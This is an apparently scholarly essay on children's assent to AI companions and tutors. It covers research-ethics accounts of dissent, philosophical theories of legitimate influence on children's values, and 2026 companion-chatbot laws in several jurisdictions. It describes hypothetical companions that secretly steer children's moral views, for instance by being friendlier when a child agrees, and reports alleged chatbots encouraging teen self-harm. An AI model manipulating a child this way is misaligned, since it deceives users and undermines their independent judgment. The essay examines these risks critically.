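In *Child's objection to non-beneficial research* (2015), Waligora, Różyńska and Piasecki distinguish two accounts of when a child's objection is binding. On the capacity-based account, a child can meaningfully refuse only if they could also have meaningfully assented. The 2013 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, read literally, implies this. On the distress-based account, the child only has to form a preference and communicate it, with or without words. If the study offers the child no benefit, finding it unpleasant is enough to make the objection binding.

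Waligora and colleagues defend the distress-based account by comparing the child with an adult. A competent woman of 31 may refuse to give a nasal swab before hearing what the study is about. Nobody can make her read the information sheet, because taking part would be supererogatory (good but beyond what duty requires). If researchers accept an uninformed refusal from her, they have no good reason to reject one from a six-year-old. Some philosophers reply that people have a loose duty to take part in research at some point in their lives. Even so, people can usually choose when to fulfil a duty of that kind.

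Martins and colleagues argue that the more harm refusing a medical treatment could do, the firmer the teenager's understanding has to be. Refusing chemotherapy can be fatal, so it would require a firmer understanding than refusing a swab, which harms nobody.

An AI companion is much closer to the swab. No child has a duty to spend time with a company's product, and a child who leaves usually loses little. So the nine-year-old's objection should be binding even if it is uninformed. The child doesn't have to explain it, and neither the company nor the companion should try to argue the child out of it. A companion that a doctor has recommended for anxiety would be a harder case.

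A school can reasonably require an AI tutor for fractions, just as it requires worksheets, so a child can't opt out just because they hate it. But the child should still be able to refuse whatever the lesson doesn't need, such as questions about home, the tutor's moral opinions or a lasting record of personal remarks. Mills and colleagues found such partial refusals manageable. Some children who were happy to act in a recorded play didn't want to appear on camera, so they performed with puppets from behind a screen.

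The distress-based account works well for needles, which children dislike, but it has a serious gap. A companion may slowly change a child's views while the child enjoys every conversation and sees nothing to object to. Respecting dissent is therefore not enough, and someone also has to tell the child what is going on.

### What assent to a companion would require

A child can't assent to an AI companion without some idea of what it is and does. Five points seem essential, and a parent or teacher could check them in about ten minutes by asking the child to explain each one back. In *Why children's research assent matters*, Norberg Wieslander, Godskesen and colleagues (2026) recommend this "teach-back" method for children with cancer because it lets adults correct any misunderstandings.

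| What the child should know | A question that checks it |
|---|---|
| The companion is a computer program | "Is there a person typing the answers?" |
| A company made it and decides how it answers | "Who chooses what it's allowed to say?" |
| Talking with it may change what the child thinks | "Could it make you change your mind about something?" |
| It remembers what the child says, and other people may see it | "If you told it a secret, who could find out?" |
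| The child can stop | "Show me how you'd stop. What happens then?" |

Knowing that the companion is a machine is only a start. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a systematic review, finds that some children understand this and still suspend disbelief to play with a chatbot socially. This can be sensible, as it is when they play with dolls, but a child who knows the companion is a machine may still treat its opinion as a friend's.

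The third point will probably be the hardest for young children, who understand what will happen to them better than they understand abstract facts about a study. "Your values may change" is a very abstract warning, so a story would work better, perhaps about a girl who talked to an app every day and ended up supporting the football team it called its favourite. An honest explanation would also include the fact that nobody knows how much this happens.

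An adult can show a child how a companion's memory works by asking it what it remembers about the child, deleting one item and asking again. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026), children aged six to eleven noticed and challenged inconsistencies in what AI toys remembered, so many would probably follow the demonstration. However, *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on social robots, warns that children may tell a robot secrets they would keep from adults, not realizing that it can pass them on. If parents can read the transcripts, the child should know that before the first conversation.

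Children need to understand that they can stop at any time, and it has to be true. A child who is told "you can stop whenever you like" and then has to continue learns that asking for their agreement was a formality. Stopping should take one step, and the AI character shouldn't plead or look sad when the child stops.

Children who understand only some of the five points could still use the companion in a limited way. For example, a five-year-old may know that it is a machine and how to stop, but not that it could change anyone's mind. With the parents' permission, it could still tell the child stories and play word games, with moral opinions switched off. If a nine-year-old understands all five points, the companion could discuss disputed questions as far as the parents allow. From about twelve, both the parents and the child should have to agree before it offers opinions. These ages come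 from medicine and should change if tests with companions give different results.

### Asking again

Children change even faster than AI companions do. *Adolescent Assent and Reconsent for Biobanking*, which concerns stored tissue samples, warns that asking children to make a difficult choice too early can harm their later options, for example when a biobank asks young children for assent and plans never to ask them again. A companion with a permanent memory has the same problem, because a nine-year-old can't sensibly decide what they will want a company to know about them at fifteen.

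A short reminder at the start of a conversation, like the assent mat, would take almost no effort. The company could ask the full set of questions once a year and whenever it adds something important, such as a voice, a longer memory or a new model that answers moral questions differently. Each time, the child should be able to delete what the companion has stored. A child who doesn't respond hasn't assented, so the companion should go back to its most limited settings.

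### When a child goes quiet

Few children will say outright that they dissent. Mills and colleagues list subtler signs that researchers watch for, including silence, hesitation, changes in body language and playful or nonsensical answers. A good teacher notices these at once. A text-based companion can't see a child looking at the floor, and a long silence may only mean that the child has gone to dinner.

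The companion doesn't have to be sure what the child means, though, because one possible mistake is much worse than the other. If it drops a subject the child wanted to continue, the child can bring it up again, but if it presses on with a subject the child was trying to escape, it has ignored a refusal. So when the child changes the subject, the companion should treat that as a refusal and follow the child to the new subject. If the child gives one-word or silly answers, it could ask once, "Shall we talk about something else?" If the child doesn't reply, it should take the silence as a yes and wait. Above all, it should not send a message an hour later to win the child back.

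Developers might want to infer a child's mood from voice or video. This could catch more dissent, but the company would have to collect far more intimate data, which it could also use to keep a bored child talking. The simpler rule of dropping a topic when the child changes the subject is safer. A tutor needs a slightly different rule, since a child who changes the subject from fractions may just find them hard. The tutor can return to fractions, but not to a question about the child's family.

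### Likeable products and empty clicks

A child may agree to keep using a companion because of feelings the companion itself created. *Knowledge Isn't Power* argues that social robots can create lasting feelings of connection and obligation, and asks whether informed consent can solve the problem. People also say yes to friends because they like them, but friendships are seldom engineered to make money. A child who feels guilty about leaving a companion is not choosing freely.

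It would help to ask the questions before the child meets the character, on a plain screen or, better, through a parent. Renewal is harder because the child, who knew little about the companion at first, knows it well after a year but may also have become very attached to it. A week's break before each renewal, with an adult asking the questions, might reduce the influence of that attachment but wouldn't remove it. This is a good reason to give a child's no more weight than a yes, since a product's appeal can push the child only towards yes.

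The other danger is that assent will become one more button to click. Adults click through terms of service without reading them, and the children in Mills and colleagues' project signed real forms just as quickly. A legal requirement would tend to produce buttons, because a regulator can easily check that a button exists but not that a ten-minute conversation took place. Requiring children to answer the questions in their own words would be better, though some parents would supply the answers.

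Having a child click "agree" without understanding could be worse than not asking, if the company later used the click as a defence. Spriggs stresses that parental permission, not assent, is meant to protect the child. By the same reasoning, a child's agreement should never reduce what a company owes the child. A companion that is unsafe for nine-year-olds is still unsafe for those who passed the quiz.

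### If the nine-year-old wants an answer

If nobody has gone through the five points with a child, a child who asks an AI "But what do *you* think?" is asking for information, not agreeing to be influenced. The question sounds like assent because the child has raised the subject and asked for an opinion. But the child may not know that a company shaped the answer, or that hearing similar answers for months might change how he or she thinks about animals.

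If the child has understood all five points and the parents allow opinions, the companion could briefly give its own, include a reason on the other side, and ask what the child thinks. If the parents have ruled out opinions, the companion should follow their decision with a nine-year-old, but tell the child that the parents would rather discuss this themselves. The same instruction would be much harder to defend for a fifteen-year-old, given the child's own freedom of thought.

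The reverse conflict is easier to settle. If the parents have asked the companion to explain why the family is vegetarian, and the child starts talking about football halfway through, the companion should talk about football. The parents can bring up vegetarianism again at dinner, because they have a right to guide their child that the companion does not share.

Renewal gives the child a chance to reconsider, but it can't fully correct an earlier mistake. Sibley and colleagues point out that adults can't justify a decision by what the child's future self will think of it, since the decision helps form that future self. If the companion has spent three years persuading the child that eating animals is wrong, or that it is fine, the twelve-year-old who agrees to continue will judge the companion partly by values it supplied.

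## Are there influences nobody may authorize?

A twelve-year-old who got her values from an AI companion is in a poor position to judge whether it should have taught them to her, because she will judge it by those same values. Asking her parents beforehand doesn't solve the problem if some influences are wrong no matter who agrees to them. Philosophers have debated since at least 1980 whether such influences exist, mostly with religious upbringing in mind.

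### Rights held in trust

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg set out the best-known version of the idea in his 1980 essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future". He sorts rights by who can hold them. Adults and children both have a right not to be assaulted. Only people who can run their own lives have a right to practise the religion they choose. Children have rights to food and care because they depend on adults for both, and they also have what Feinberg calls rights-in-trust.

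A right-in-trust is an adult's right to choose, which other people must save for a child until the child is old enough to use it. In a passage quoted in Millum's *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, Feinberg argues that people can violate such a right "in advance". A two-month-old can't walk down the pavement, but anyone who cut off the baby's legs would already have violated the child's right to do so later. Parents cannot waive such a right, because they are only looking after it, and the child cannot waive it either. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), a commentary on Feinberg's essay, describes his trustee as protecting children's rights partly against the children themselves.

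Feinberg still thought parents could pass on their values. As Franklin-Hall (2019) points out in *What Parents May Teach their Children*, he wrote that they are "permitted and indeed expected" to do so by example and precept, so long as they let schools expose the child to other influences.

It is less clear how open the future has to be. In one place Feinberg wants education to leave a child with "as many open opportunities as possible", and in another he worries only about "certain key options". Claudia Mills objects in *The child's right to an open future?* (2003) that no upbringing keeps every option open. A child who practises the violin for two hours a day can't spend those hours training as a gymnast. Parents who let a child sample six religions have ruled out the experience of growing up inside one.

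Millum accepts that a right to a reasonable range of options is more plausible, but says Feinberg gives no way to decide which options it should include. He also thinks the example of cutting off a baby's legs is misleading, because that is an assault on the baby today. And he denies that the rights people have as adults can be extended back to their childhood, because respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. If Amitabh agrees today to lend his pen, it doesn't matter that he would refuse tomorrow. *No right to an open future* (2025) goes further, arguing that talk of such a right only obscures the interests that matter.

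The pen is a weak comparison for a child's values, because Amitabh can get his pen back. These objections don't refute Feinberg's central idea that something done to a nine-year-old can wrong the adult that child becomes, even if the parents agreed to it. But his theory hardly covers persuasion. Someone persuaded at nine that eating meat is wrong can still order a steak at 25, so no option has been closed.

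### Clayton's ban on enrolment

The philosopher Matthew Clayton thinks persuasion can be wrong even when every option stays open. *Anti-Perfectionist Childrearing* (Clayton, 2013) argues that parents may not enrol their children in contested views of the good life. Parents enrol a child when they baptise her, encourage her to pray or teach her that a religion is true, with the aim of making her a believer. Clayton thinks atheists who encourage a young child to reject religion do the same wrong, and that enrolling a child isn't excused by a good education that would let her leave the faith later.

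The argument starts with the state. People don't choose the state they are born into, and it forces them to do things. Many liberals, following John Rawls, conclude that a government should not promote a religion even if that would improve people's lives, because citizens who rejected the religion would be living by ends that others had set. Clayton points out that children don't choose their parents either, and that parents also use force and have an enormous effect on how their children's lives go.

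Even if a four-year-old has no convictions to override, Clayton argues, the adult she becomes will have some and may look back and reject what her parents did. Parents have a weighty reason to avoid this. They can't predict what their child will believe, since free people disagree about religion, and they can raise her adequately without enrolling her in a faith. Clayton concludes that they should wait. Hohl (2025), in *Is It Morally Permissible for Parents to Attempt to Convince Their Children*, reports one of Clayton's comparisons, in which a surgeon shouldn't give a comatose patient a nose job but should let the patient wake up and decide.

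Clayton still wants parents to develop a child's ability to reason about how to live, and also a sense of justice, because nobody can live independently among people who ignore their duties to others. His rule is mainly about what parents aim at, and effects they merely foresee count for much less. Parents may therefore let a small girl dance even if she might grow up to think dancing ungodly, since they aren't trying to shape her beliefs.

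Franklin-Hall replies that no upbringing is neutral. Children pick up values that nobody set out to teach, and he has seen preschoolers in Manhattan take an interest in whose apartment is bigger. Parents who hold back leave their child's values to temperament and the surrounding culture, and they can often foresee the result. The grown child might reject that upbringing too. If an adult could reasonably reject any upbringing, the possibility of rejection doesn't count against a religious one in particular. He also doubts that parents can teach justice without relying on a contested view, because a child soon asks why she has to be fair when she doesn't want to.

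This is a strong objection to Clayton's view of parents, who can't step out of their child's life. It is much weaker as a defence of an AI companion, because a companion can avoid taking sides on eating meat without leaving the child uncared for.

### What families may share

Brighouse and Swift's *Family Values* (2014) bases parents' rights on the value of a close relationship with the child, and it permits parents more influence than Clayton does. A mother may take her son to temple and tell him why it matters to her, whether or not her religion is true. This permission is limited because her son also needs to become able to reflect on different ways of living and choose among them.

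Swift later explained that this permission is narrow. According to Hohl, he thinks an atheist may share her atheism with her child so that the child understands her, but may not try to make the child an atheist just because she believes atheism is correct.

Hohl finds this too strict. She thinks parents may try to convince a child of a religion, or of veganism, simply because they believe in it, provided they don't try to control what the child ends up believing. They have to encourage questions, tell the truth, respect other views, not punish disagreement and not make the child profess agreement. They must also make sure the child spends time with adults who hold different views and whom the parents do not control. Atheist parents, for example, should let a Christian friend make the case for Christianity.

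Her account also ultimately rests on the parents' intentions, but an outsider could observe whether her conditions are met. It is therefore the easiest of these theories to apply to a machine, whose maker's motives may be mixed or unknown.

### Why approval at 25 proves little

Suppose Nora and Sam are both nine and haven't decided whether eating animals is wrong. Over three years, Nora's companion nudges her towards thinking it is, and Sam's nudges him towards thinking it isn't. Neither child notices. At 25, Nora is a vegetarian, Sam runs a barbecue restaurant, and each is glad to have had that companion.

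Sam's and Nora's approval can't show that their companions were right about animals, because eating meat would then be both wrong and fine. It also can't distinguish a fair influence from an unfair one, because each would have approved of whichever companion they happened to get. If they had swapped companions at nine, and the nudging works, Sam would now be the grateful vegetarian and Nora would own the restaurant. Both influences could still be legitimate, since two legitimate upbringings can lead to opposite beliefs, as happens with Catholic and Quaker families.

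Approval in adulthood is weak evidence that a childhood companion was fair. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that equal numbers of children have companions that treat them fairly and companions that steer them, and that at 25, 95% of the first group and 90% of the second approve. Of every 185 people who approve, 95 had a fair companion. That is 51%, barely above the 50% we would expect without knowing whether they approved. Disapproval is more informative because people who were steered express it in spite of the influence. Of every 15 people who disapprove, 10 had a companion that steered them.

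Clayton partly avoids this problem, since he asks parents to consider a possible rejection in advance and doesn't treat later approval as an excuse. But a very effective influence would make rejection unlikely, and parents might then say they had nothing to worry about. He could answer that setting another person's ends is wrong, and that doing it thoroughly makes it no better. That seems to me the right reading of his view, but it means the adult's verdict supports his conclusion less than his argument suggests.

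Feinberg noticed a version of the circle himself. Parents help create the interests that later make up the child's good, so they can't simply consult that good when deciding which interests to create. He answered that parents should start with the child's own temperament and inclinations and strengthen those. This is sensible advice about whether a child should take up the violin or football, but it helps less with whether she should eat meat, because few children have an inborn inclination either way. A companion that has talked with a child for years may also be unable to tell her own inclinations from the ones it has encouraged.

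Adults who try to change their own values face a similar puzzle. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) asks whether a person's new values are continuous with the old ones. If they are, the person has hardly changed. If they aren't, it is hard to see how the change was the person's own doing. A nine-year-old has far fewer values of her own to start from than an adult does.

### When later approval counts for more

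Nora's approval would be better evidence if she had seriously considered the alternative. Suppose that at 24 she spends a year with a ranching family, hears their case and still thinks her companion did well by her. That would strengthen the evidence, but the year may come too late. In *Creating Carnists*, Fischer and Fredericks discuss the worry that people raised not to eat pork may still find it disgusting after losing their faith. If Nora feels sick at the smell of grilling meat, she can't give the ranchers' arguments a fair hearing. Exposure to other views works better while a child's own are still forming, and it has to come from people the companion's maker didn't choose, so a second chatbot from the same company wouldn't count.

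It also matters how the companion persuaded her. If it told her that pigs feel pain and that many spend their lives in crowded sheds, she can check both claims at 25 and decide whether they justify giving up bacon. If it sounded delighted every time she left a sausage on her plate, it gave her no claim to check. Reasons can mislead too, since a companion could give only the true ones that favour its side. And parents can't raise a toddler on arguments, because, as Franklin-Hall says, children care about things well before they can make judgments about them. But nobody needs a companion to raise the child, so it is fairer to require a companion to persuade with reasons than to require this of a parent.

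Reversibility is the least convincing of these repairs, although an influence that Nora could easily shake off does less damage if it was a mistake. Fischer and Fredericks point out that people may lose more by changing in one direction than in the other. Someone raised on a plant-based diet who starts eating meat can keep her favourite bean salad, while someone who gives up meat loses her grandmother's chicken soup. According to Franklin-Hall, Clayton has argued that leaving the family's beliefs can feel like betraying one's parents. A child might feel the same about a beloved companion, and deleting the companion's memory wouldn't change that. Some of the best influences are also hard to reverse, and few parents would want their children to find it easy to give up the belief that cruelty is wrong.

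So Nora's approval has some weight if she knows how the companion influenced her, can examine its reasons, met people who disagreed while she was still making up her mind, and could change her view without great loss. But if these conditions are met, they provide most of the justification and her approval adds little. People can also check most of them while she is nine, instead of waiting sixteen years.

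### What the theories imply for AI tutors and companions

Feinberg, Clayton, Brighouse, Swift and Hohl developed these arguments about parents, schools and the state. The conclusions here about AI products are inferred from those arguments, and the philosophers might not accept all of them.

| Theory | What an AI product could do | What it could not do, even with the parents' permission |
|---|---|---|
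| Feinberg's open future, on the moderate reading | Argue for a view, if the child also meets other views | Leave the child unable to consider the alternatives |
| Clayton's ban on enrolment | Teach facts, reasoning and fairness, and describe rival views | Try to make the child a vegetarian, a believer or an atheist |
| Brighouse and Swift's shared family life | Explain what the parents believe, and say that it is their belief | Stand in for the parents in passing on their convictions |
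| Hohl's influence without control | Give an opinion with honest reasons, and welcome disagreement | Lie, punish disagreement or become the dominant influence on the child's values |

On Brighouse and Swift's account, parents may do some things in person that they can't hand over to a product. A father who prays with his daughter at bedtime is sharing his life with her, but he isn't doing so if he ticks a box to have an AI companion pray with her instead. Hohl's theory, by contrast, doesn't allow parents themselves to control what their child comes to believe, so they can't authorize a company to do it for them.

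Clayton's focus on aims is a problem here. A company may have no wish to make children vegetarians or meat-eaters, but it may tune its companion to keep them talking, and the companion may do this by agreeing with whatever they already half believe. A rule against trying to shape beliefs might not cover this. Franklin-Hall uses his view that parents are responsible for effects they can foresee to defend religious parents, but it is a better model for a company, which can foresee more than any parent if it has millions of transcripts.

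The theories come closest to agreeing about schools. Clayton and Swift disagree about what parents may do at home, but in a pamphlet on faith schools written with Mason and other colleagues, they propose banning state-funded schools from giving religious instruction that promotes a faith. Every child would still be entitled to civic, religious, ethical and moral education. By the same standard, a state school's AI tutor could explain why Muslims fast during Ramadan but couldn't urge a pupil to fast.

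### Is eating animals a question of justice?

What these theories imply about eating meat depends on what kind of question it is. Hohl reports that Clayton counts views for and against eating animals among the contested ideals that parents should not impose. She quotes his example of two children who both eat meat, in which he faults the parent who "might aim to create carnivores" but not the one who wants a balanced diet.

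But Clayton also wants parents to teach children their duties to others. If those others include animals, teaching a child not to eat them is more like teaching her not to hit a classmate than like baptising her. A company can't settle this by calling meat a lifestyle choice, because that is one of the positions in dispute.

Fischer and Fredericks try to avoid the dispute by arguing that adults who care for children should give them plant-based diets for the children's own sake, even if adults may eat meat. Some of their evidence is about health, and some is about prejudice. In one study, White Canadian children who saw a sharper divide between humans and animals also showed more prejudice against Black people. In another, people became less prejudiced against immigrants after reading about animals' mental abilities. Fischer and Fredericks admit that no single study is conclusive and that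 the effects of early upbringing are poorly understood. The prejudice studies they describe measured or changed beliefs about animals. None tested whether changing a child's diet makes the child less prejudiced, so this part of the argument is suggestive at best.

They are more persuasive when they say that raising a child to eat meat is also a choice. At a Fourth of July picnic, they saw a girl staring at other people's fruit and vegetables while she picked at a hot dog. Her parent told her there would be no ice cream unless she ate her meat, and other adults began to chant "Eat your meat!" A companion that says nothing about meat leaves a child with that kind of pressure. This is a reason to let her hear the other side, but it doesn't entitle a company to push back in secret.

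### Opinions, reasons and steering

When a nine-year-old asks whether it is wrong to eat animals, the companion could answer, "I think it's wrong, because pigs can suffer." Feinberg's theory allows this, and so does Hohl's if the companion is honest and accepts disagreement from the child. The answer would break Clayton's rule if the aim was to win the child over, though a single answer to a direct question is a borderline case. The child at least knows that the companion has taken a side, and can argue back. Parents can reasonably allow or forbid such opinions.

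Giving reasons on several sides is easier to defend, and all the theories leave room for it. The companion could say that pigs feel pain, that many families have eaten meat together for generations, and that people disagree about how much each matters. Fischer and Fredericks distinguish giving children information from requiring them to declare a belief, and this answer doesn't require the child to declare one. Parents might want to handle the subject themselves for now, but on Feinberg's view or Hohl's, they are not entitled to keep their child from ever hearing the other side.

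Steering means choosing what to say over many conversations so that a child ends up with a particular view. Nora's companion picked a bedtime story about a clever piglet. A week later it brought up her love for the neighbour's dog and asked whether a pig was really so different. It was a little warmer on the days she skipped the bacon, but it never told her that eating animals was wrong. Sam's companion made jokes about rabbit food and kept asking about his grandfather's barbecue. Any one of these messages would be harmless from a friend. But Nora had nobody to argue with, unlike the girl at the picnic, who was under cruder pressure but knew who wanted her to eat the hot dog and could resent them for it.

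Secretly steering a child on a contested question is the best candidate for an influence that nobody may authorize. Clayton would call it enrolment and Hohl would call it control. The relationship that Brighouse and Swift want to protect doesn't justify a company in doing it. Feinberg's theory is the least clear here. Nora can still eat meat whenever she likes, so the theory would condemn the steering only if she had become unable to take the alternative seriously. Her parents can't authorize it if they have no right to control her beliefs themselves. Nora can't agree to something she doesn't know about, and it would prove little if she found out at 25 and didn't mind.

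Vegetarian parents can still make their case at dinner as often as their daughter will listen. A companion can still encourage children repeatedly not to bully anyone, though the companion has no good reason to hide what it is doing.

A child may ask the same question every week and get the same honest answer, so repetition alone isn't steering. A companion is more suspicious if it keeps raising the subject itself, tells stories that all favor the same view, or is friendlier when the child agrees. A parent who read one evening's transcript would probably miss these patterns. Someone would have to compare months of conversations, preferably from many children, and usually only the company has those.

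## Laws that apply whatever the parent or child agrees to

Cot makers have to meet a safety standard that rules out dangerously wide gaps between the bars, even if a parent understands the risk and accepts it. Some lawmakers and child-safety advocates want to treat AI companions the same way. Parents can't inspect a companion as they can a cot, and some will never open its settings. If something goes wrong, the company can also use the parents' permission as an excuse.

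Rules that families cannot waive are easiest to defend when no reasonable family would want an exception, as with a ban on AI companions that encourage children to starve themselves. Such rules are harder to defend on questions where families disagree for good reasons, such as religion or whether to eat meat.

Deaths and lawsuits drove the new laws and explain their focus on suicide, sex and emotional dependence. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in 2025 and that his family blames his conversations with ChatGPT. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a Florida teenager who died by suicide after apparent encouragement from a chatbot, and a companion that allegedly encouraged another teenager to harm a parent. In October 2026 eight states sued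 OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Many of these claims remain allegations.

### California's Adam's Law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It covers "companion chatbots", which Eichen and Leong (2026) describe in *Adam's Law* as systems that give adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. The law can apply even if a company doesn't market its product as a companion, so it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. Colleges that offer a chatbot only for education are exempt, but schools for younger children are not. An AI tutor that remembers a pupil and chats about her weekend could therefore fall under the law.

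Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for people under eighteen. Apps will mostly establish or estimate a user's age by requesting a signal from the operating system or app store that puts the user in one of four age brackets. The signal depends on the age someone entered when setting up the account. In a web browser, where there may be no signal, California's draft rules would accept facial analysis, identity documents or cryptographic proof of age, but not an age that users type in themselves.

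Before releasing a new or substantially changed companion, the company must assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The assessment covers physical and financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, highly offensive intrusions on privacy, and illegal discrimination. Like research review, it happens in advance, but the company does it alone and needs nobody's approval. The list of harms also omits changes in a child's values. A companion could turn thousands of nine-year-olds against their parents' religion and still pass, unless the change caused severe distress or another listed harm.

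Independent auditors must check existing products for compliance by January 2029 and every two years after that. A company must also arrange an audit before it releases an update that its own assessment shows to be riskier for children. Startups had complained about the cost of an earlier version of the bill, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue need no audit until 2032. This is a large exemption, since a small firm can make a toy that talks with many children. The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit.

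### What a parent in California can change

| Feature | Rule for users under 18 | Can a parent change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of earlier conversations | Off by default, with looser rules from 16 | Yes |
| Push notifications | Off by default | Yes |
| Time in one session | One hour by default | Yes |
| Total time per day | Two hours by default | Yes |
| Romantic talk, claims to have feelings, excessive praise | The company must take reasonable measures to prevent them | No |
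| Encouraging self-harm, emotional reliance or hidden use | The company must take reasonable measures to prevent it | No |

If a child's account has no linked parent account, the defaults stay locked. Adam's Law therefore combines permission with fixed rules. It lets parents control memory, probably the feature that matters most for long-term influence. Parents might switch it on so that their daughter doesn't have to keep explaining her nut allergy, without realizing that it also lets the companion keep returning to a moral question for months.

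The definition of memory also has a gap. It excludes information that a company needs to "enable user preferences". Such a preference could be harmless, like wanting examples about horses, but a company might argue that a child's stated dislike of meat is also a preference.

The law protects children in dangerous homes better than the original CHATBOT Act. If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either alert a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. It may alert the parent only if doing so doesn't risk serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child that it is alerting the parent.

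### What happened to SB 243

SB 243, California's first AI companion law, has been in force only since January 2026. It required companies to tell users they knew to be minors that they were talking with AI, suggest a break every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. SB 1119 replaces these duties with a longer list but keeps SB 243's requirement that every companion have a protocol for conversations about suicide.

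Companies also lose an easy defence, because they can no longer escape the duties by not knowing how old their users are.

SB 1119 removes the old duties to minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new ones don't start until 1 July. On a plain reading, California's companion law will have no specific rule against sexually explicit conversations with children for those six months, although other laws may still apply.

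Parts of SB 1119 revive ideas that the legislature had recently rejected. According to Xin Yanyan's *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), a Fudan University comparison of Chinese and American rules, SB 243 lost two of its strongest provisions. One would have stopped companies from using unpredictable rewards to keep children engaged, and EFF objected that the evidence of addiction was too weak. The other required independent audits, which industry groups opposed as costly and unproven. SB 1119 brought audits back within a year. The business coalition behind CalChamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, but by April 2026 even this coalition called the bill an important step in the right direction.

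### Twelve states, and New York's second attempt

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve states with companion bot laws by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Iowa, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to disclose that the user is talking with AI and to respond to signs of suicide or self-harm. Ten add protections for minors, generally against sexual content, manipulative rewards and emotional dependence.

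Most of the ten apply these protections only when a company knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor. Connecticut's law is unusual because it restricts companions based on what they could do. A company may not offer one to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the companion "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. This test is hard for a general-purpose chatbot to meet, since a determined teenager can sometimes get around its safeguards.

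New York was one of the two states without special protections for minors. Its 2025 law, as WSHU (2025) reported, required crisis referrals and a reminder every three hours that the companion wasn't human. On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much stricter one, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature that companies may not provide to minors. They include:

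- suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has emotions, even as a fictional character
- implying a personal or professional relationship with the child, or the role of an authority figure
- flattery, and unprompted questions about the child's feelings
- using personal matters that the child mentioned in an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago
- messages framed as the chatbot's "personal opinions or emotional appeals", even if the child asks for them

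Parents can't authorize any of these. A company may offer them only to users it has established are adults, and a contract waiving the company's liability is void. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for the bill, praised it as the work of people "who put kids first" rather than of the industry it regulates.

The law covers almost any generative AI that converses, so it affects far more than companions. An AI tutor that introduced itself as the child's teacher might be claiming the role of an authority figure. The law exempts "research or technical assistance" by a system that can't discuss anything else, but it is unclear whether teaching fractions counts. Toy chatbots will have to change too. Many of the children Xiao and colleagues studied asked their toys how the toys felt about them, and in New York a toy could no longer say that it liked them.

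Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection and AI, told the Associated Press that several of the categories are broad or undefined. She asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The attorney general can write more detailed rules, and companies will need them, because a violation can cost up to $25,000.

### What the European Union and China forbid

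The EU's AI Act has banned some uses of AI outright since February 2025. Article 5(1)(b), as quoted by the British law firm Wiggin, forbids systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system has "the objective, or the effect, of materially distorting" someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of an AI toy that encourages children to complete increasingly risky challenges.

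Because the rule includes the words "or the effect", a firm that only wants to keep children talking can break it without intending to change their behaviour. But the ban applies only if a system meets every condition, as the German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices*. It would be hard to show that a change in a child's moral views is "significant harm". Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* adds that the distortion must go beyond "lawful persuasion", so openly giving a child reasons would probably be lawful.

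Months of hidden steering would be a stronger case. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, under the guidelines on the related ban on manipulation, regulators should consider cumulative effects and how reversible the harm is. A regulator applying this guidance would look at a year of conversations instead of one evening's, but would still have to show serious harm.

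China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. According to the full Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), Article 14 forbids companies to offer minors virtual relatives, virtual partners or similar intimate relationships. Children under fourteen need a guardian's consent to use any other service the rules cover. Companies must also provide a mode for minors, in which guardians can receive safety alerts, see an overview of use, block particular characters and limit spending. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that the rules exclude learning services that don't involve continuing emotional interaction.

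The final text relies less on guardians' consent than the December 2025 draft did. As Xin explains, the draft would have let minors use emotional companionship services with a guardian's explicit consent. The government replaced that provision with the ban on intimate relationships, which no guardian can waive.

China is also the only one of these governments that regulates values directly. Article 8 prohibits content that violates "socialist core values" or spreads "historical nihilism", the official term for challenges to the Communist Party's account of history. Article 11 applies the same values to training data. Xin compared China's draft with SB 243 and New York's first law, and argues that the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool and leave users to manage the relationship, while China's approach builds values into the product. California and New York have since moved closer to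 China on dependence and flattery, but neither tells companies which moral or political views a chatbot should hold.

### Which rules affect a child's values

| Law | What it mainly covers | Closest it comes to values |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1119 | Self-harm, sexual content, dependence, advertising | Turns memory off by default and restricts praise |
| Most other state laws | Disclosure, self-harm, sexual content | Limits emotional manipulation of minors |
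| New York's October 2026 law | Simulated relationships, flattery, secrecy, sexual content | Bars a chatbot from offering opinions as its own |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Exploiting children in ways that do significant harm | Could cover hidden steering if the harm is serious |
| China's rules of July 2026 | Virtual relatives and partners, dependence, forbidden content | Requires content to fit official values |

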